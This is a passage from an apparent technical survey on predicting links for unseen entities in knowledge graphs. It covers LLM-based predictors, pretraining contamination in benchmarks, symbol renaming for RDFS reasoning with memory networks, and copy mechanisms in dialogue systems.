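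On ATOMIC, the MRR was only 0.025. Its relations connect an event to things like a person's intentions, and Wang and colleagues consider these relations harder to infer from the meaning of the phrases. An earlier model scored 0.0002. It started with BERT's vectors and adjusted them during training, but only for entities in the training triples, so the vectors of unseen entities no longer matched the others. BLP and iHT avoid this problem because they compute the vectors of old and new entities with the same encoder.

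### Large language models as link predictors

Since then, most text-based work has moved to much larger language models. One approach uses them to supply extra information about entities. *Type-Less yet Type-Aware Inductive Link Prediction with Pretrained Language Models* (De Bellis, Bufi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that a model cannot distinguish Lionel Messi from Cristiano Ronaldo if it only has the type "footballer" for each, although only Messi played for Barcelona. The system has a language model complete six sentences about every entity, including "Paris is a type of" and "Paris is located in", and passes the language model's internal vector at the point where the answer would come to a message-passing network. This did better than similar systems when the graph was sparse and type labels were scarce.

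Another approach trains the language model to produce the answer. With versions of Llama 2, *GS-Quant* (2026) reports an MRR of up to 0.61 on WN18RR and 0.45 on FB15k-237. ComplEx reaches 0.44 on WN18RR. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) encodes an entity's position in the graph as a series of discrete codes. A language model ranks candidates from the codes, and information about structurally similar entities refines the ranking. The paper reports the best MRR and Hits@10 on FB15k-237 among the methods it compares.

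These are the strongest recent scores on the standard benchmarks, but nearly all the test entities also occur in training. A new entity without facts would presumably have no position to encode. Descriptions still help in this setting. In *Enhancing Knowledge Graph Completion with Entity Neighborhood and Relation Context* (2025), adding descriptions to a model that already receives neighbouring facts raised its MRR on Wikidata5M from 0.386 to 0.433.

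*Knowledge Reasoning Language Model* (2025) more directly compares its language model, KRLM, with several models that read no text. It tests them in the entity-inductive setting, where all the entities are new but come with facts. The table shows the best MRR for each kind of model, with or without further training on the target graph.

| Pair of graphs | Best model without text | KRLM |
|---|---|---|
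| FB15k-237, pair 1 | 0.530 | 0.541 |
| FB15k-237, pair 2 | 0.557 | 0.557 |
| FB15k-237, pair 3 | 0.519 | 0.522 |
| FB15k-237, pair 4 | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| NELL-995, pair 1 | 0.806 | 0.682 |

The language model brings almost no improvement on Freebase and does much worse on NELL. Text seems to help most when the new entity has few or no facts, the case BLP and iHT were built for.

### New to the graph, but not to the language model

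The entity descriptions in FB15k-237 and Wikidata5M come from Wikipedia, and so does much of BERT's pretraining text. Even if a benchmark keeps every triple about Lionel Messi out of the training graph, the pretraining text may still contain the answers. In that case the test measures recall of pretraining text rather than the ability to handle new entities.

*DuetGraph* (2025) describes a check for whether the entity texts in WN18RR were in BERT's pretraining data. For each text, it takes the tokens to which BERT gives the lowest probability. If those probabilities are still high enough, the check counts the text as probably part of the pretraining data, as it did for over 70 percent of the texts. This isn't proof, because a dictionary definition may be easy to predict without having been memorised.

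Sakai, Kamigaito and colleagues (2023), in *Does Pre-trained Language Model Actually Infer Unseen Links in Knowledge Graph Completion?*, changed the text instead. They kept the structure of each graph and made four kinds of altered copies:

- **Shuffled names.** Each entity gets the name of another one.
- **Random names.** Each entity gets a meaningless string of letters.
- **Wrong descriptions.** The descriptions move to other entities, with or without shuffled names.
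- **Random text.** The descriptions become strings of letters, with or without random names.

When names are shuffled or replaced with random ones, the program makes the same replacements in the descriptions, so the text still agrees with the graph. Recalled facts about the real entities are then useless, but a model that understands the text can still get information from the descriptions. Sakai and colleagues trained four text-based link predictors on these data, once from pretrained weights and once from random ones. All the entities occur in training, so the experiment measures the effect of recall separately from the effect of entities being new.

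On the original data, pretrained weights always helped. Accuracy fell when the names changed, but pretrained weights still helped some models, which Sakai and colleagues attribute to a general ability to read. When both names and descriptions lost their connection to the graph, random starting weights did about as well as pretrained ones or better. On Wikidata5M, where they could test only one model, pretraining made a significant difference only with the original names and descriptions, which suggests that the model was recalling facts from pretraining.

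Prior knowledge also hindered learning. KGT5, a model that writes the answer as text, could not learn the altered versions of WN18RR from pretrained weights, even after many rounds of training, but it could from random weights.

Sakai and colleagues then asked Vicuna-13B and Llama-2-13B, both small models by 2026 standards, to choose from 100 candidates without any training on the graph. Hits@10 was high with the original names and dropped sharply with altered ones. They conclude that these predictions rest on pretrained knowledge. The prompts gave the models little else to use, so the result is weaker evidence about models that are trained on the graph.

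iHT's results without pretraining are also evidence against the objection. When it started from random weights, it had no pretraining text to recall, but its MRR on unseen entities was still 0.525, compared with 0.612 for the full model. Most of its accuracy must therefore come from the descriptions and the training graph. Sakai and colleagues found that the query entity's description contains the correct answer for 15 percent of test triples on WN18RR but under 5 percent on the other two graphs.

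### Entities that are newer than the model

The cleanest test uses entities that didn't exist when the language model was trained. In *AgREE*, Zhao, Conia and colleagues (2025) collected 332 entities that first appeared between January and May 2025, such as films, albums and television series, with 3,664 test triples covering 90 relations. They compared two link predictors with their own system, an agent that uses the language model DeepSeek-V3, whose training data ends in July 2024. The agent searches Wikipedia and the web until it judges that it has found enough. The table gives the percentage of queries with the correct answer ranked first.

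| System | Wikidata5M | Entities from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SimKGC, which reads descriptions with BERT | 59.7 | 14.8 |
| KGT5 with neighbouring facts and descriptions | 62.7 | 0.0 |
| AgREE, which searches the web | 67.2 | 45.2 |

SimKGC loses 45 points and KGT5 loses its entire score. These drops are much larger than shuffled names alone would explain, but the two test sets also contain different kinds of questions. The agent loses 22 points even though it can look things up, so the new questions are probably harder, and lost recall can account for only part of the drop.

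AgREE's lead also comes from doing a different task. When the agent was asked for the genre of the series *Love Scout*, its first search returned a text that called the series a romance drama, so the agent copied a published fact instead of inferring a missing one. Looking facts up is often the better method for maintaining a graph, but it doesn't work for facts that nobody has written down.

Questions about single facts show the effect of the training cutoff more directly. *Composition Collapse* (2026) tested language models on 31 facts about events after their training data ended, each worded four ways. The share they answered reliably was 55 to 72 percentage points lower than for older facts. The sample is small, and the models received no descriptions.

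The drop in accuracy on new entities can disappear when the model has text to read. In *Exploring Graph Learning Tasks with Pure LLMs* (2025), Llama-2-13B sorted computer science papers into topics using only each paper's text, without training for the task. Its accuracy was 55.2 percent on an older collection and 57.7 percent on papers from 2023, which its training data could not have included. The newer collection wasn't easier in general, since the accuracy of a standard graph network without a language model fell from 69.9 to 65.3 percent.

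The two results are consistent because a paper's text usually contains enough to determine its topic, whereas a one-line description of a television series doesn't include its cast. Facts the language model recalls from pretraining matter when the text doesn't determine the answer, as in many link prediction queries.

Other researchers have built invented worlds to separate the two abilities. *SynthWorlds* (2025) pairs documents about real entities with parallel documents about invented ones, and uses the difference in a model's scores to measure the value of its prior knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Adapt to Domains?* (2024) rewrites WordNet in gibberish, so that "sugar" becomes "arghl" in every definition that mentions it. Researchers could apply both designs to link prediction on unseen entities.

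### Is recall a fault?

Sakai and colleagues call the use of pretrained weights or descriptions a "cheat setting" and recommend that future evaluations leave out both. This makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model infers new links from known ones. For completing Wikidata, though, it doesn't matter whether the model inferred a link. If a language model ranks Barcelona first among Messi's clubs because of its pretraining text, the graph still gains a correct fact.

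The usual metrics may even undervalue this knowledge. Alam, van Harmelen and Acosta (2023) point out in *Towards Semantically Enriched Embeddings for Knowledge Graph Completion* that a language model may give a correct answer that the graph doesn't contain, which these metrics then count as wrong.

The reply holds only for entities that people had already written about. A benchmark full of famous people and places will overstate how well the model does on a start-up founded last week, a little-known person or the contents of a company's private database. A lookup table is also useless for these entities. A fair estimate of accuracy on them requires test entities from after the model's training cutoff, and *AgREE* suggests that accuracy there can be much lower.

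### What the description has to provide

A pretrained language model can help only with entities that have a description. In the biomedical graph of the BioBLP study, Daza and colleagues found data of some kind for 73,131 of 106,337 entities, which left about 31 percent with nothing to encode. Only the 5,814 diseases had text, and for a few of these the text was just the name. The data for proteins were amino acid sequences and the data for drugs were molecular structures, which need their own encoders.

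The description also has to be correct, though this matters less if the entity has an informative name. Sakai and colleagues found that wrong descriptions did little harm when the names stayed the same. But the name Maria reveals little about a new person. If somebody attaches a Spanish painter's description to a new Greek biologist called Maria, BLP will compute the painter's vector, and the graph has no facts about the biologist to contradict it.

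Finally, the description has to distinguish the entity from others. "A country in the Caucasus" and "a state in the southeastern United States" separate the two Georgias, but identical descriptions would cause the same tie as identical names. BLP also reads only the first 32 tokens on the smaller graphs, so if two biologists called Maria have descriptions that differ only after that point, they get the same vector, and the model will predict the same birthplace, employer and nationality for both.

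## Does replacing names with arbitrary symbols let a reasoner move to a new graph?

Names and descriptions can help a link predictor, but they contribute nothing to a deduction and can cause errors, as when confusing the two Georgias put Atlanta in the Caucasus. In their 2019 paper, Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore use a program to replace the names in a graph with arbitrary symbols from a fixed pool before their network processes it. They call this step normalisation. The network still uses a lookup table, but its rows no longer belong to particular entities, so a new graph can use the same rows as an old one.

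### Why renaming is harmless in a deduction

Their graphs are written in RDF, a web standard for triples, and its extension RDFS, which adds a few words with a fixed meaning. The relation "type" links a thing to a class it belongs to, and "subClassOf" links a class to a wider one. Thirteen rules determine what a graph entails. Two of them are:

- (x, subClassOf, y) and (y, subClassOf, z) imply (x, subClassOf, z)
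- (z, type, x) and (x, subClassOf, y) imply (z, type, y)

Take a graph with three facts:

- (Athens, type, Capital)
- (Capital, subClassOf, City)
- (City, subClassOf, Place)

It entails, among other things, (Athens, type, Place). Now replace Athens with a7, Capital with a912, City with a30 and Place with a455. The facts become:

- (a7, type, a912)
- (a912, subClassOf, a30)
- (a30, subClassOf, a455)

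The same two rules now yield (a7, type, a455), which is the old conclusion in the new symbols. This works for any graph, because x, y and z in the rules can stand for anything. If T is a set of facts, F a triple and π a renaming, then

T entails F exactly when π(T) entails π(F).

The renaming must meet two conditions. First, different names must get different symbols, or facts about one entity would attach to another, as in the Georgia mistake. RDF gives every entity a unique identifier in the form of a web address, so the two Georgias stay distinct. Second, the renaming must leave the RDF and RDFS words unchanged, because the rules use "type" and "subClassOf". Everything else gets a symbol, including relations such as capitalOf.

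Conventional reasoning programs work the same way whatever names they are given. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (Singh, Bhatia and Mutharaju, 2023) gives the example of a program that derives Socrates' mortality from "every man is mortal" and does the same if the words are A, B and x. A neural network has to get this property from its design or its training data, and most of the neural systems the survey compares can't move to a new domain.

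### What is left in the table

The symbol a7 might stand for Athens in one training graph, a protein in the next and a relation in a third. What the network learns about Athens from the first graph doesn't apply to a7 in the others, so a7's embedding row can't accumulate facts about any of them.

Renaming shrinks the table from 811,261 rows to 3,033, including those for the RDF and RDFS words. The training set has 2,464 graphs with about 830 different names each, so an original name occurs on average in only two or three graphs, whereas a symbol occurs in roughly 680. Training with renaming therefore reaches every row many times. It was also about 40 times faster, and took a day instead of more than a week.

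Ebrahimi and colleagues plotted the trained vectors in two dimensions. The arbitrary symbols form a single cluster, while most of the RDFS words lie outside it, with related ones such as "domain" and "range" close together. This separation is desirable because only the RDFS words keep the same meaning from graph to graph.

### Ten rounds of attention

The model is a memory network, which stores its input as a list of vectors and consults the list repeatedly. It takes a graph of at most 1,000 triples and one query triple, and answers whether the graph entails the query:

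1. For each triple in the graph, it looks up the vectors of the three parts, each 20 numbers long, and combines them into one memory vector m.
2. It turns the query triple into a vector u in the same way.
3. It computes attention weights p from the dot products of u with the memory vectors.
4. It adds up a second set of triple vectors, c, using these weights, and adds the result to u.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until it has done them ten times. Each round is called a hop.
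6. A final matrix and a softmax turn the last u into "yes" or "no".

Written out, one hop is

pᵢ = softmax(u · mᵢ), new u = u + p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + …

In step 1, the network multiplies each part of a triple by fixed weights that depend on its position, because a plain sum would give (Capital, subClassOf, City) and (City, subClassOf, Capital) the same vector. For the k-th of the 20 numbers, the weight is 2/3 − k/60 for the head, 1/3 + k/60 for the relation and k/20 for the tail.

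Given this design, the model might deduce (a7, type, a455) by following a chain of triples. The first hop could give most weight to (a7, type, a912), which would add information about a912 to u. The second hop could then find (a912, subClassOf, a30), and so on along the chain.

The trained network doesn't seem to work this way. In *Towards Bridging the Neuro-Symbolic Gap*, a longer account of the same system, Ebrahimi, Eberhart and colleagues varied the number of hops from one to ten, and the results on the training collection hardly changed. They conclude that a single hop can perform several steps of inference, but it is also possible that many test questions don't require a chain of steps.

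### Results without retraining

Ebrahimi and colleagues sampled the training graphs from about 20 ontologies, which are formal vocabularies for subjects such as genes or diseases. For each graph, the reasoning program Apache Jena computed the entailed triples, which were the valid ones. To make invalid triples, another program shuffled the entities in triples and discarded any results that were entailed.

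They then tested the network on four collections without retraining it. The first is a held-out tenth of the training collection. The second, Linked Data, has 20,527 graphs from published datasets, such as a museum catalogue and an agricultural thesaurus. The third has 21 graphs from unrelated fields, including cryptography and inline hockey. The fourth has two synthetic graphs that require reasoning chains of up to ten steps. For comparison, they trained the same network on the original names.

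Each number in the last two columns of the table is the average of the share of valid triples that the network accepted and the share of invalid triples that it rejected, both taken from the 2021 paper. Guessing would give about 50 percent.

| Test graphs | Accuracy, renamed | Accuracy, original names | Average of the two shares, renamed | Average of the two shares, original names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
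| Linked Data | 96 | 43 | 96 | 72 |
| Held-out tenth | 90 | 82 | 90 | 84 |
| Different fields | 69 | 61 | 73 | 62 |
| Synthetic | 52 | 48 | 52 | 48 |

Renaming helps in every row, but the accuracy gap of 96 to 43 on Linked Data exaggerates the benefit. The network processes queries in batches of 100. A program pads short batches with blanks, and the accuracy figures count the network's failures to label them as blank. With the original names, the network accepted 98 percent of the valid triples and rejected 46 percent of the invalid ones, so most of the drop to 43 must come from blanks. Without the blanks, renaming is still clearly better, at 96 against 72.

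Surprisingly, the network did best on Linked Data, which it wasn't trained on. Ebrahimi and colleagues suspect that these graphs have a simpler structure. Figures in an earlier version of the study, *Reasoning over RDF Knowledge Bases using Deep Learning* (Ebrahimi, Sarker and colleagues, 2018), suggest a more specific reason. On average, 85 percent of the inferred facts in a Linked Data graph are axiomatic triples, which the RDFS standard declares true in every graph. An example is (type, range, Class), which means that whatever follows "type" is a class. These triples contain only RDF and RDFS words, which the renaming leaves alone, so the network can memorise them during training. They make up only 20 percent of the inferred facts in the training collection and 12 percent in the graphs from different fields.

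Another experiment suggests that the standard test is easy. Ebrahimi and colleagues removed the position weights, so the network could no longer tell a triple from its reverse, such as "every capital is a city" from "every city is a capital". Its F1 for valid triples only fell from 96 to 95 on Linked Data, and it rose from 68 to 75 on the graphs from different fields. A reasoner that ignores direction should make many mistakes, so the direction of a triple evidently seldom matters in these tests.

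### Invalid triples that look valid

The network can reject a shuffled triple without consulting the graph if the triple looks unlike anything a rule would produce. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore also made harder negatives by replacing one part of a valid triple with something else whose type fits there. In the example above, this might turn (Athens, type, City) into (Athens, type, River). After renaming, the two could be (a7, type, a30) and (a7, type, a611), which have the same form, so the network can distinguish them only by using the facts in memory.

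The table shows the network's results on the harder kind of negative after training on each kind. All figures are percentages.

| Test graphs, harder negatives | Negatives in training | Valid triples accepted | Invalid triples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked Data | ordinary | 98 | 16 |
| Linked Data | harder | 72 | 56 |
| Different fields | ordinary | 68 | 50 |
| Different fields | harder | 57 | 82 |
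| Synthetic | ordinary | 51 | 52 |
| Synthetic | harder | 23 | 80 |

On Linked Data, the network with ordinary training classified nearly every triple as valid and recognised only 16 percent of the invalid ones. Training on harder negatives raised this to 56 percent, but the network also rejected more valid triples. The average of the shares of valid and invalid triples it classified correctly rose only from 57 to 64 percent. The reported accuracies, 86 and 91 percent, are much higher, probably because they include the blanks.

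The improvement was larger on the graphs from different fields, where the average rose from 59 to about 70 percent. On the synthetic graphs the average didn't rise, and the network only output "no" more often.

### Deductions deeper than those in training

The depth of an entailed fact is the number of rounds of rule application a conventional reasoner needs to reach it. Ebrahimi and colleagues give depth 0 to the facts already in the graph and depth 1 to the axiomatic triples, so real deduction starts at depth 2. The table shows the percentage of facts the network accepted at each depth. All the facts are valid, so a perfect reasoner would accept 100% at every depth. AGROVOC is the agricultural thesaurus in Linked Data.

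| Depth | Share of training facts | AGROVOC | Different fields | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 5 | 46 |
| 1 | 8 | 91 | 75 | 87 |
| 2 | 67 | 98 | 80 | 55 |
| 3 | 24 | 100 | 47 | 45 |
| 4 | 1 or less | no such facts | 34 | 46 |
| 5 to 10 | none | no such facts | no such facts | 36 to 46 |

The network does best on facts of depth 2, which make up two thirds of its training facts, and worse on deeper ones, except on AGROVOC. On the synthetic graphs, its performance hardly changes between depths 3 and 9, as if it were guessing. Three quarters of the facts in these graphs have a depth of 8 or more, and the training set has none that deep. Ebrahimi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chains in real graphs rarely exceed three or four steps, so this weakness may matter little in practice.

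The memory network's weaker performance on longer chains matters for the claim that it has learned to reason. The conditional theorem prover kept its accuracy on chains much longer than those it was trained on. If the memory network had learned the two subclass rules, it should also have performed better on longer chains.

The oddest row is depth 0, where the network rejected nearly all the facts given in the graph, even though a graph entails its own facts and these were in the network's memory. Ebrahimi and colleagues expected this because the training queries never included given facts. Most of the few other entailed facts that the network rejected came from a single rule, that every class is a subclass of itself. The network seems to have learned more about what new conclusions usually look like than about which facts follow from others.

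### A larger graph and corrupted data

The most direct test of transfer came later. Chowdhury, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Networks for RDFS reasoning*, took the network that Ebrahimi and colleagues had already trained and applied it to CaLiGraph, a graph extracted from Wikipedia's categories and lists. They also trained a new copy on CaLiGraph for comparison. These are the F1 scores for valid triples:

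| Version of CaLiGraph | Trained on CaLiGraph | Not retrained |
|---|---|---|
| about 300,000 triples | 76 | 66 |
| about 4.5 million triples | 70 | 68 |
| about 54 million triples | 82 | 73 |

The old network does only moderately worse than the new one, so some of what it learned carries over. It's hard to judge how much, because the results don't include the invalid triples. If half the queries were valid, a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 67. The old network is probably better than that program, since 62 to 70 percent of the triples it accepted were valid.

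Chowdhury and colleagues also replaced a share of the names in the input with random others and graded the answers against the uncorrupted graph. F1 was 57 with 10 percent of names corrupted and 53 with 30 percent. They call this graceful degradation but find it surprising that more errors made so little difference. The drop may be small because F1 was already low. A deduction from two subclass facts involves four names, so if errors are random, all four are intact about 66 percent of the time at the 10 percent error rate and 24 percent at the 30 percent rate. A network that used these facts should have lost much more accuracy. At every error rate, only about half of the triples it accepted were valid, so it may have been close to guessing.

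Another limit is that the network can hold only 1,000 triples, so Chowdhury and colleagues cut CaLiGraph into pieces of that size. If (Athens, type, Capital) and (Capital, subClassOf, City) end up in different pieces, nobody asks the network about (Athens, type, City), because neither piece entails it. The network also answers one query at a time, so finding everything that a graph with 800 names entails would take about 800 × 800 × 800 queries, or 512 million.

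Singh and colleagues argue that renaming doesn't really solve the problem of unseen names, since a test graph can't have more names than the pool has symbols. They are right, but the size of the memory is a tighter limit than the size of the pool. A memory of 1,000 triples can hold at most 3,000 different names, which is about the size of the pool. A larger pool would be easy to train because the symbols are interchangeable, but a larger memory would be harder because, according to Chowdhury and colleagues, training already takes a long time at 1,000 triples.

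### Arbitrary names and a large language model

A large language model can read any string, so it doesn't need a program to rename its input. *Assessing Logical Inference Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Hosokawa, Chakraborty and Morita, 2025) tested whether names affect such a model's deductions. It gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, facts and RDFS rules in a prompt and compared the model's conclusions with Jena's. The prompts used real names, random eight-character strings, or real names shuffled so that each was in the wrong place.

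In the hardest condition, the model had to choose three rules out of six and apply them all. Its F1, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.89 with real names and 0.88 with random strings, but fell to 0.71 with shuffled names, which are misleading. The smaller GPT-4o mini scored 0.64 with real names, 0.56 with random strings and 0.30 with shuffled names.

GPT-4o mini also made an error that real names encourage. One prompt gave the rule that anything with a "residence" is a person, and the fact that the athlete Camille Leblanc-Bazinet has the residence Boulder, Colorado. The model correctly concluded that Leblanc-Bazinet is a person, but added that Boulder is a "Residence", which doesn't follow from the prompt. If the relation had been called a31, its name would not have suggested this.

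### What link prediction loses

Link prediction, unlike deduction, does lose something when the names go. Suppose a program renames everything in the six-fact graph, which contains no RDFS words. The facts about Claire become:

- (a5, a31, a2), formerly (Claire, bornIn, Paris)
- (a2, a9, a4), formerly (Paris, capitalOf, France)
- (a5, a77, a4), formerly (Claire, hasNationality, France)

John's facts are now (a6, a31, a8) and (a8, a9, a3), and the question about his nationality is (a6, a77, ?). A model could still find the correct answer, a3, by analogy with Claire, but it has only this one example. A DistMult model trained on Wikidata would have learned its vectors for bornIn and hasNationality from facts about a very large number of people. Renaming the relations discards this information, so the model has to work out again in each graph which relations go together.

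Performance probably drops less if only the entity names are replaced. The ReFactor GNN, which keeps only its trained relation vectors, predicted links well in graphs full of new entities.

Renaming entities removes the evidence in their names and descriptions. If the only fact a graph records about John and about Maria is that they were born in Athens, renaming makes them interchangeable. This is right for deduction, because the rules imply the same things about both. In link prediction, a model that reads the names could guess that Maria is a woman and John is a man, but after renaming it would have to make the same guess for both.

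## What do copy mechanisms and pointer networks add?

The memory network of Ebrahimi and colleagues gives a yes-or-no answer about one triple at a time, so listing everything a graph entails would take an enormous number of queries. A network that writes out the entailed facts would avoid this, but it has to be able to output the entities' names. Ordinary text-generating networks generate each word from a fixed output vocabulary, which doesn't include entities added after training.

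Pointer networks and copy mechanisms can select words from the input, so they are not limited to a fixed vocabulary. In 2019, Ebrahimi and colleagues listed both among the insufficient fixes but did not test them.

### An answer that is a position in the input

*Pointer Networks* (Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly, 2015) addresses problems whose answer is a selection from the input. One is the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around a set of pins. With 10 pins, the answer is a sequence of pin numbers from 1 to 10, and with 500, the numbers go up to 500. A fixed output vocabulary would therefore require a separate model for each number of pins.

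Their pointer network has two LSTMs. The encoder reads the input and produces a vector e_j for each entry j. The decoder produces the answer one step at a time and has a state d at each step. The network then scores every input entry:

u_j = v · tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d)

The matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector v are learned, and tanh maps each number to one between −1 and 1. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

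p(the output is position j) = softmax(u)_j

Suppose the input has three entries with scores 3, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the network outputs position 1. If a fourth entry with a score of 2 is added, the network chooses among four positions, with probabilities of about 0.64, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.24. It needs no new parameters, because W₁, W₂ and v have the same size for any input length.

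Ordinary attention computes the same weights but uses them to average the input vectors, and the network then chooses a word from its fixed vocabulary. The pointer network skips both steps and uses the weights as its output.

Vinyals and colleagues trained one pointer network on convex hull problems with 5 to 50 points and tested it on problems with up to 500. The table shows the percentage of problems for which it found exactly the right outline, and the percentage of the true area its outlines covered.

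| Points | Exactly right | Area covered |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.0 | 99.6 |
| 50 | 69.6 | 99.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 99.9 |
| 200 | 22.1 | 99.9 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 99.2 |

The pointer network works only approximately on inputs ten times longer than any in training. On large problems it nearly always gets at least one point wrong, although its outline is almost the same as the correct one.

Another of their problems is closer to deduction because the answer is a list of triples. The task is to divide the area between the points into triangles according to a geometric rule, and each triangle is given as three positions in the input. The network got 80.7 percent of the answers entirely right with 5 points and 22.6 percent with 10. With 50 points it got none entirely right, although it found 52.8 percent of the triangles. Scores for parts of an answer can therefore be much higher than scores for whole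 answers.

In all these problems, the inputs are coordinates. The network can handle a point it was not trained on because the two coordinates contain everything that matters about the point. An entity's name doesn't contain everything that matters about the entity.

### Copying or generating

A pure pointer network can output only what is in its input. A program that answers questions in sentences also needs ordinary words such as "was" and "in", so it needs both a vocabulary and a way to copy. Raghu, Gupta and Mausam (2018), in *Disentangling Language and Knowledge in Task-Oriented Dialogs*, combine the two with a gate g, a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes for each output word:

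P(w) = g × P_generate(w) + (1 − g) × P_copy(w)

P_generate is a probability distribution over the vocabulary. P_copy(w) is the sum of the attention weights at every input position where w occurs.

Suppose the input contains the facts (Maria, bornIn, Patras) and (Patras, locatedIn, Greece), and the user asks where Maria was born. The word "Patras" is not in the vocabulary, so P_generate(Patras) = 0. "Athens" is in the vocabulary but not in the input, and its P_generate is 0.5 because many people in the training data were born there. The attention weight is 0.7 on "Patras" in the first fact and 0.1 on "Patras" in the second. If g is 0.25, then

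P(Patras) = 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × (0.7 + 0.1) = 0.60

P(Athens) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.125

so the program answers correctly. Without copying, "Patras" would have a probability of exactly zero, however long the training, and the program would probably answer "Athens".

The network in *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Eric and Manning, 2017) has no gate. It makes a single choice from the vocabulary plus all the positions in the input. With a vocabulary of 1,229 words and an input of 50 words, it has 1,279 options.

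### Naming an entity and representing it

Copying lets the network output the name of an unseen entity, but the network still has to select which name to output, and that depends on the vectors the encoder computes for the input.

Suppose the input has two facts about new people, (Maria, bornIn, Patras) and (Nikos, bornIn, Volos), and the question is again where Maria was born. Many systems represent all unknown words with one vector. Both facts then become (unknown, bornIn, unknown), and the question becomes "Where was unknown born?" The network can learn that the answer is the word after "bornIn", so it will copy a place and not a person, but it cannot tell which of the two places is right.

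Giving each unknown word its own random vector solves this problem. "Maria" then has the same vector in the question as in the first fact, so attention can match them. The vector contains no information about Maria, but it works as a label, as it does in a neural theorem prover. An encoder that reads the letters of a name would also distinguish Maria from Nikos.

Balaraman and Magnini (2019), in *A Robust Data-Driven Approach for Dialogue State Tracking of Unseen Slot Values*, built a system with a separate score for each half. It works out what a user wants, such as which type of food, by giving every possible value v a probability:

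probability(v) = σ(copy score + value score)

The copy score adds up the attention scores of the words in the user's sentence that also occur in the value v. The value score compares the vector of v with a vector for the sentence. If a restaurant guide adds Eritrean food after training, a user who says "Eritrean" still produces a copy score for it. If a user asks for somewhere "inexpensive", the copy score for "cheap" is zero, and the system has to rely on the value score.

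### Restaurants that open after training

Many experiments on copying use programs that help people book restaurants. The program's database is usually a small knowledge graph, with triples for facts such as each restaurant's address and price range. The database changes whenever a restaurant opens, so the program has to handle new entities.

Eric and Manning tested their network on real conversations of this kind. They let it copy a word only if it was an entity in the database and had already occurred in the conversation. They also added the entity's type, one of eight, to the word's vector as a list of eight numbers with a single 1, so that a new restaurant at least had a vector that marked it as a restaurant.

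Copying raised the F1 for the entities in the program's answers from 67.1 to 71.6, and the types raised it to 72.9. Eric and Manning write that the types help with new entities, but they did not test new entities separately. On their development data, the types did not raise this F1 (72.5 without them and 72.3 with). Somebody also has to supply the types, as somebody had to supply the classes for Pons and colleagues' class averages.

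The bAbI Dialog benchmark makes the comparison possible. It consists of simulated conversations, with two test sets. One uses the restaurants from training, and the other uses restaurants from the other half of the database, which do not appear in training. The table shows the percentage of the program's responses that were exactly right and the percentage of conversations in which every response was right.

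| Model | Responses, known entities | Responses, new entities | Conversations, known entities | Conversations, new entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copying | 97.2 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 0 |
| Simple copying | 96 | 73.6 | 49.1 | 0 |
| Mem2Seq | 97.7 | 75.6 | 66.3 | 0 |
| BoSsNet | 97.3 | 91.7 | 65.6 | 18.5 |
| GLMP | 99.2 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 21.7 |

Mem2Seq copies from a memory that stores every word separately. Raghu and colleagues developed BoSsNet and also ran the three models above it. The last row comes from *Global-to-Local Memory Pointer Networks for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (Wu, Socher and Xiong, 2019).

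The network without copying still gets two thirds of its responses right with new restaurants, presumably because many responses don't contain a restaurant's name or address. Adding a simple copy mechanism improves this by only six points. BoSsNet and GLMP improve it much more by representing the new entities better and training the network to copy them.

### What made the difference

BoSsNet differs from simple copying in three ways:

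- **Reading entries as sequences.** Each sentence and each database triple has its own place in memory, and a GRU reads it in both directions. The vector of a new restaurant therefore depends on the words around it. To copy a word, the network first weighs the memory entries and then the words inside each entry, and multiplies the two weights.
- **A separate loss for the gate.** This loss pushes g towards 0 for words that come from the database and towards 1 for all others.
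- **Hiding words.** During training, the program randomly drops some of the database words, so that the network has to use the surrounding words to decide what to copy.

Raghu and colleagues removed these one at a time. The table shows the percentage of correct responses with new entities. In the easier task, the program only has to turn the user's wishes into a database query.

| Version of BoSsNet | Database queries | Full conversations |
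|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100 | 91.7 |
| Without reading entries as sequences | 93.5 | 81.4 |
| Without the loss for the gate | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| Without hiding words | 79.2 | 78.1 |

A network that can copy doesn't necessarily do so. Without the loss for the gate, BoSsNet scored no better on full conversations than the network that can't copy (67.4), because it sometimes learned to generate database words from its vocabulary. Without the hiding, it memorised which words to copy without learning in which contexts to copy them. All versions got at least 94 percent of responses right in full conversations about known restaurants, so a test on those restaurants alone would hardly have shown the difference.

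GLMP first gives every memory entry a number between 0 and 1, which it later uses to reduce the influence of irrelevant entries. It then writes a sketch with empty slots, such as "@poi is @distance away", where "@poi" stands for a place. Finally, it fills each slot by pointing at a database triple and copying its last part. During training, Wu and colleagues replaced a few random input words with an "unknown" symbol, for much the same reason that Raghu and colleagues hid words.

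Their tests also suggest that the encoder matters most for new entities. When they removed the step that adds information about the conversation to the memory, accuracy on database queries with new entities fell from 100 to 90.4 percent. When they removed the filter, accuracy on full conversations hardly changed (92.4 percent without it, 92.0 with it). The filter helped more on real conversations between drivers and an in-car assistant, where the F1 for entities fell from 57 to 46 without it. Those databases are larger, so the filter probably helps find the right entry among many.

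Real conversations give similar results to the simulated ones. Raghu and colleagues replaced a growing share of the entity names in two sets of human conversations with new ones. Human judges found BoSsNet's answers about restaurants useful in 77% of cases with the original names and 80% when half of the names were new. The share fell from 51% to 35% for Mem2Seq and from 27% to 22% for simple copying.

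### Several new entities at once

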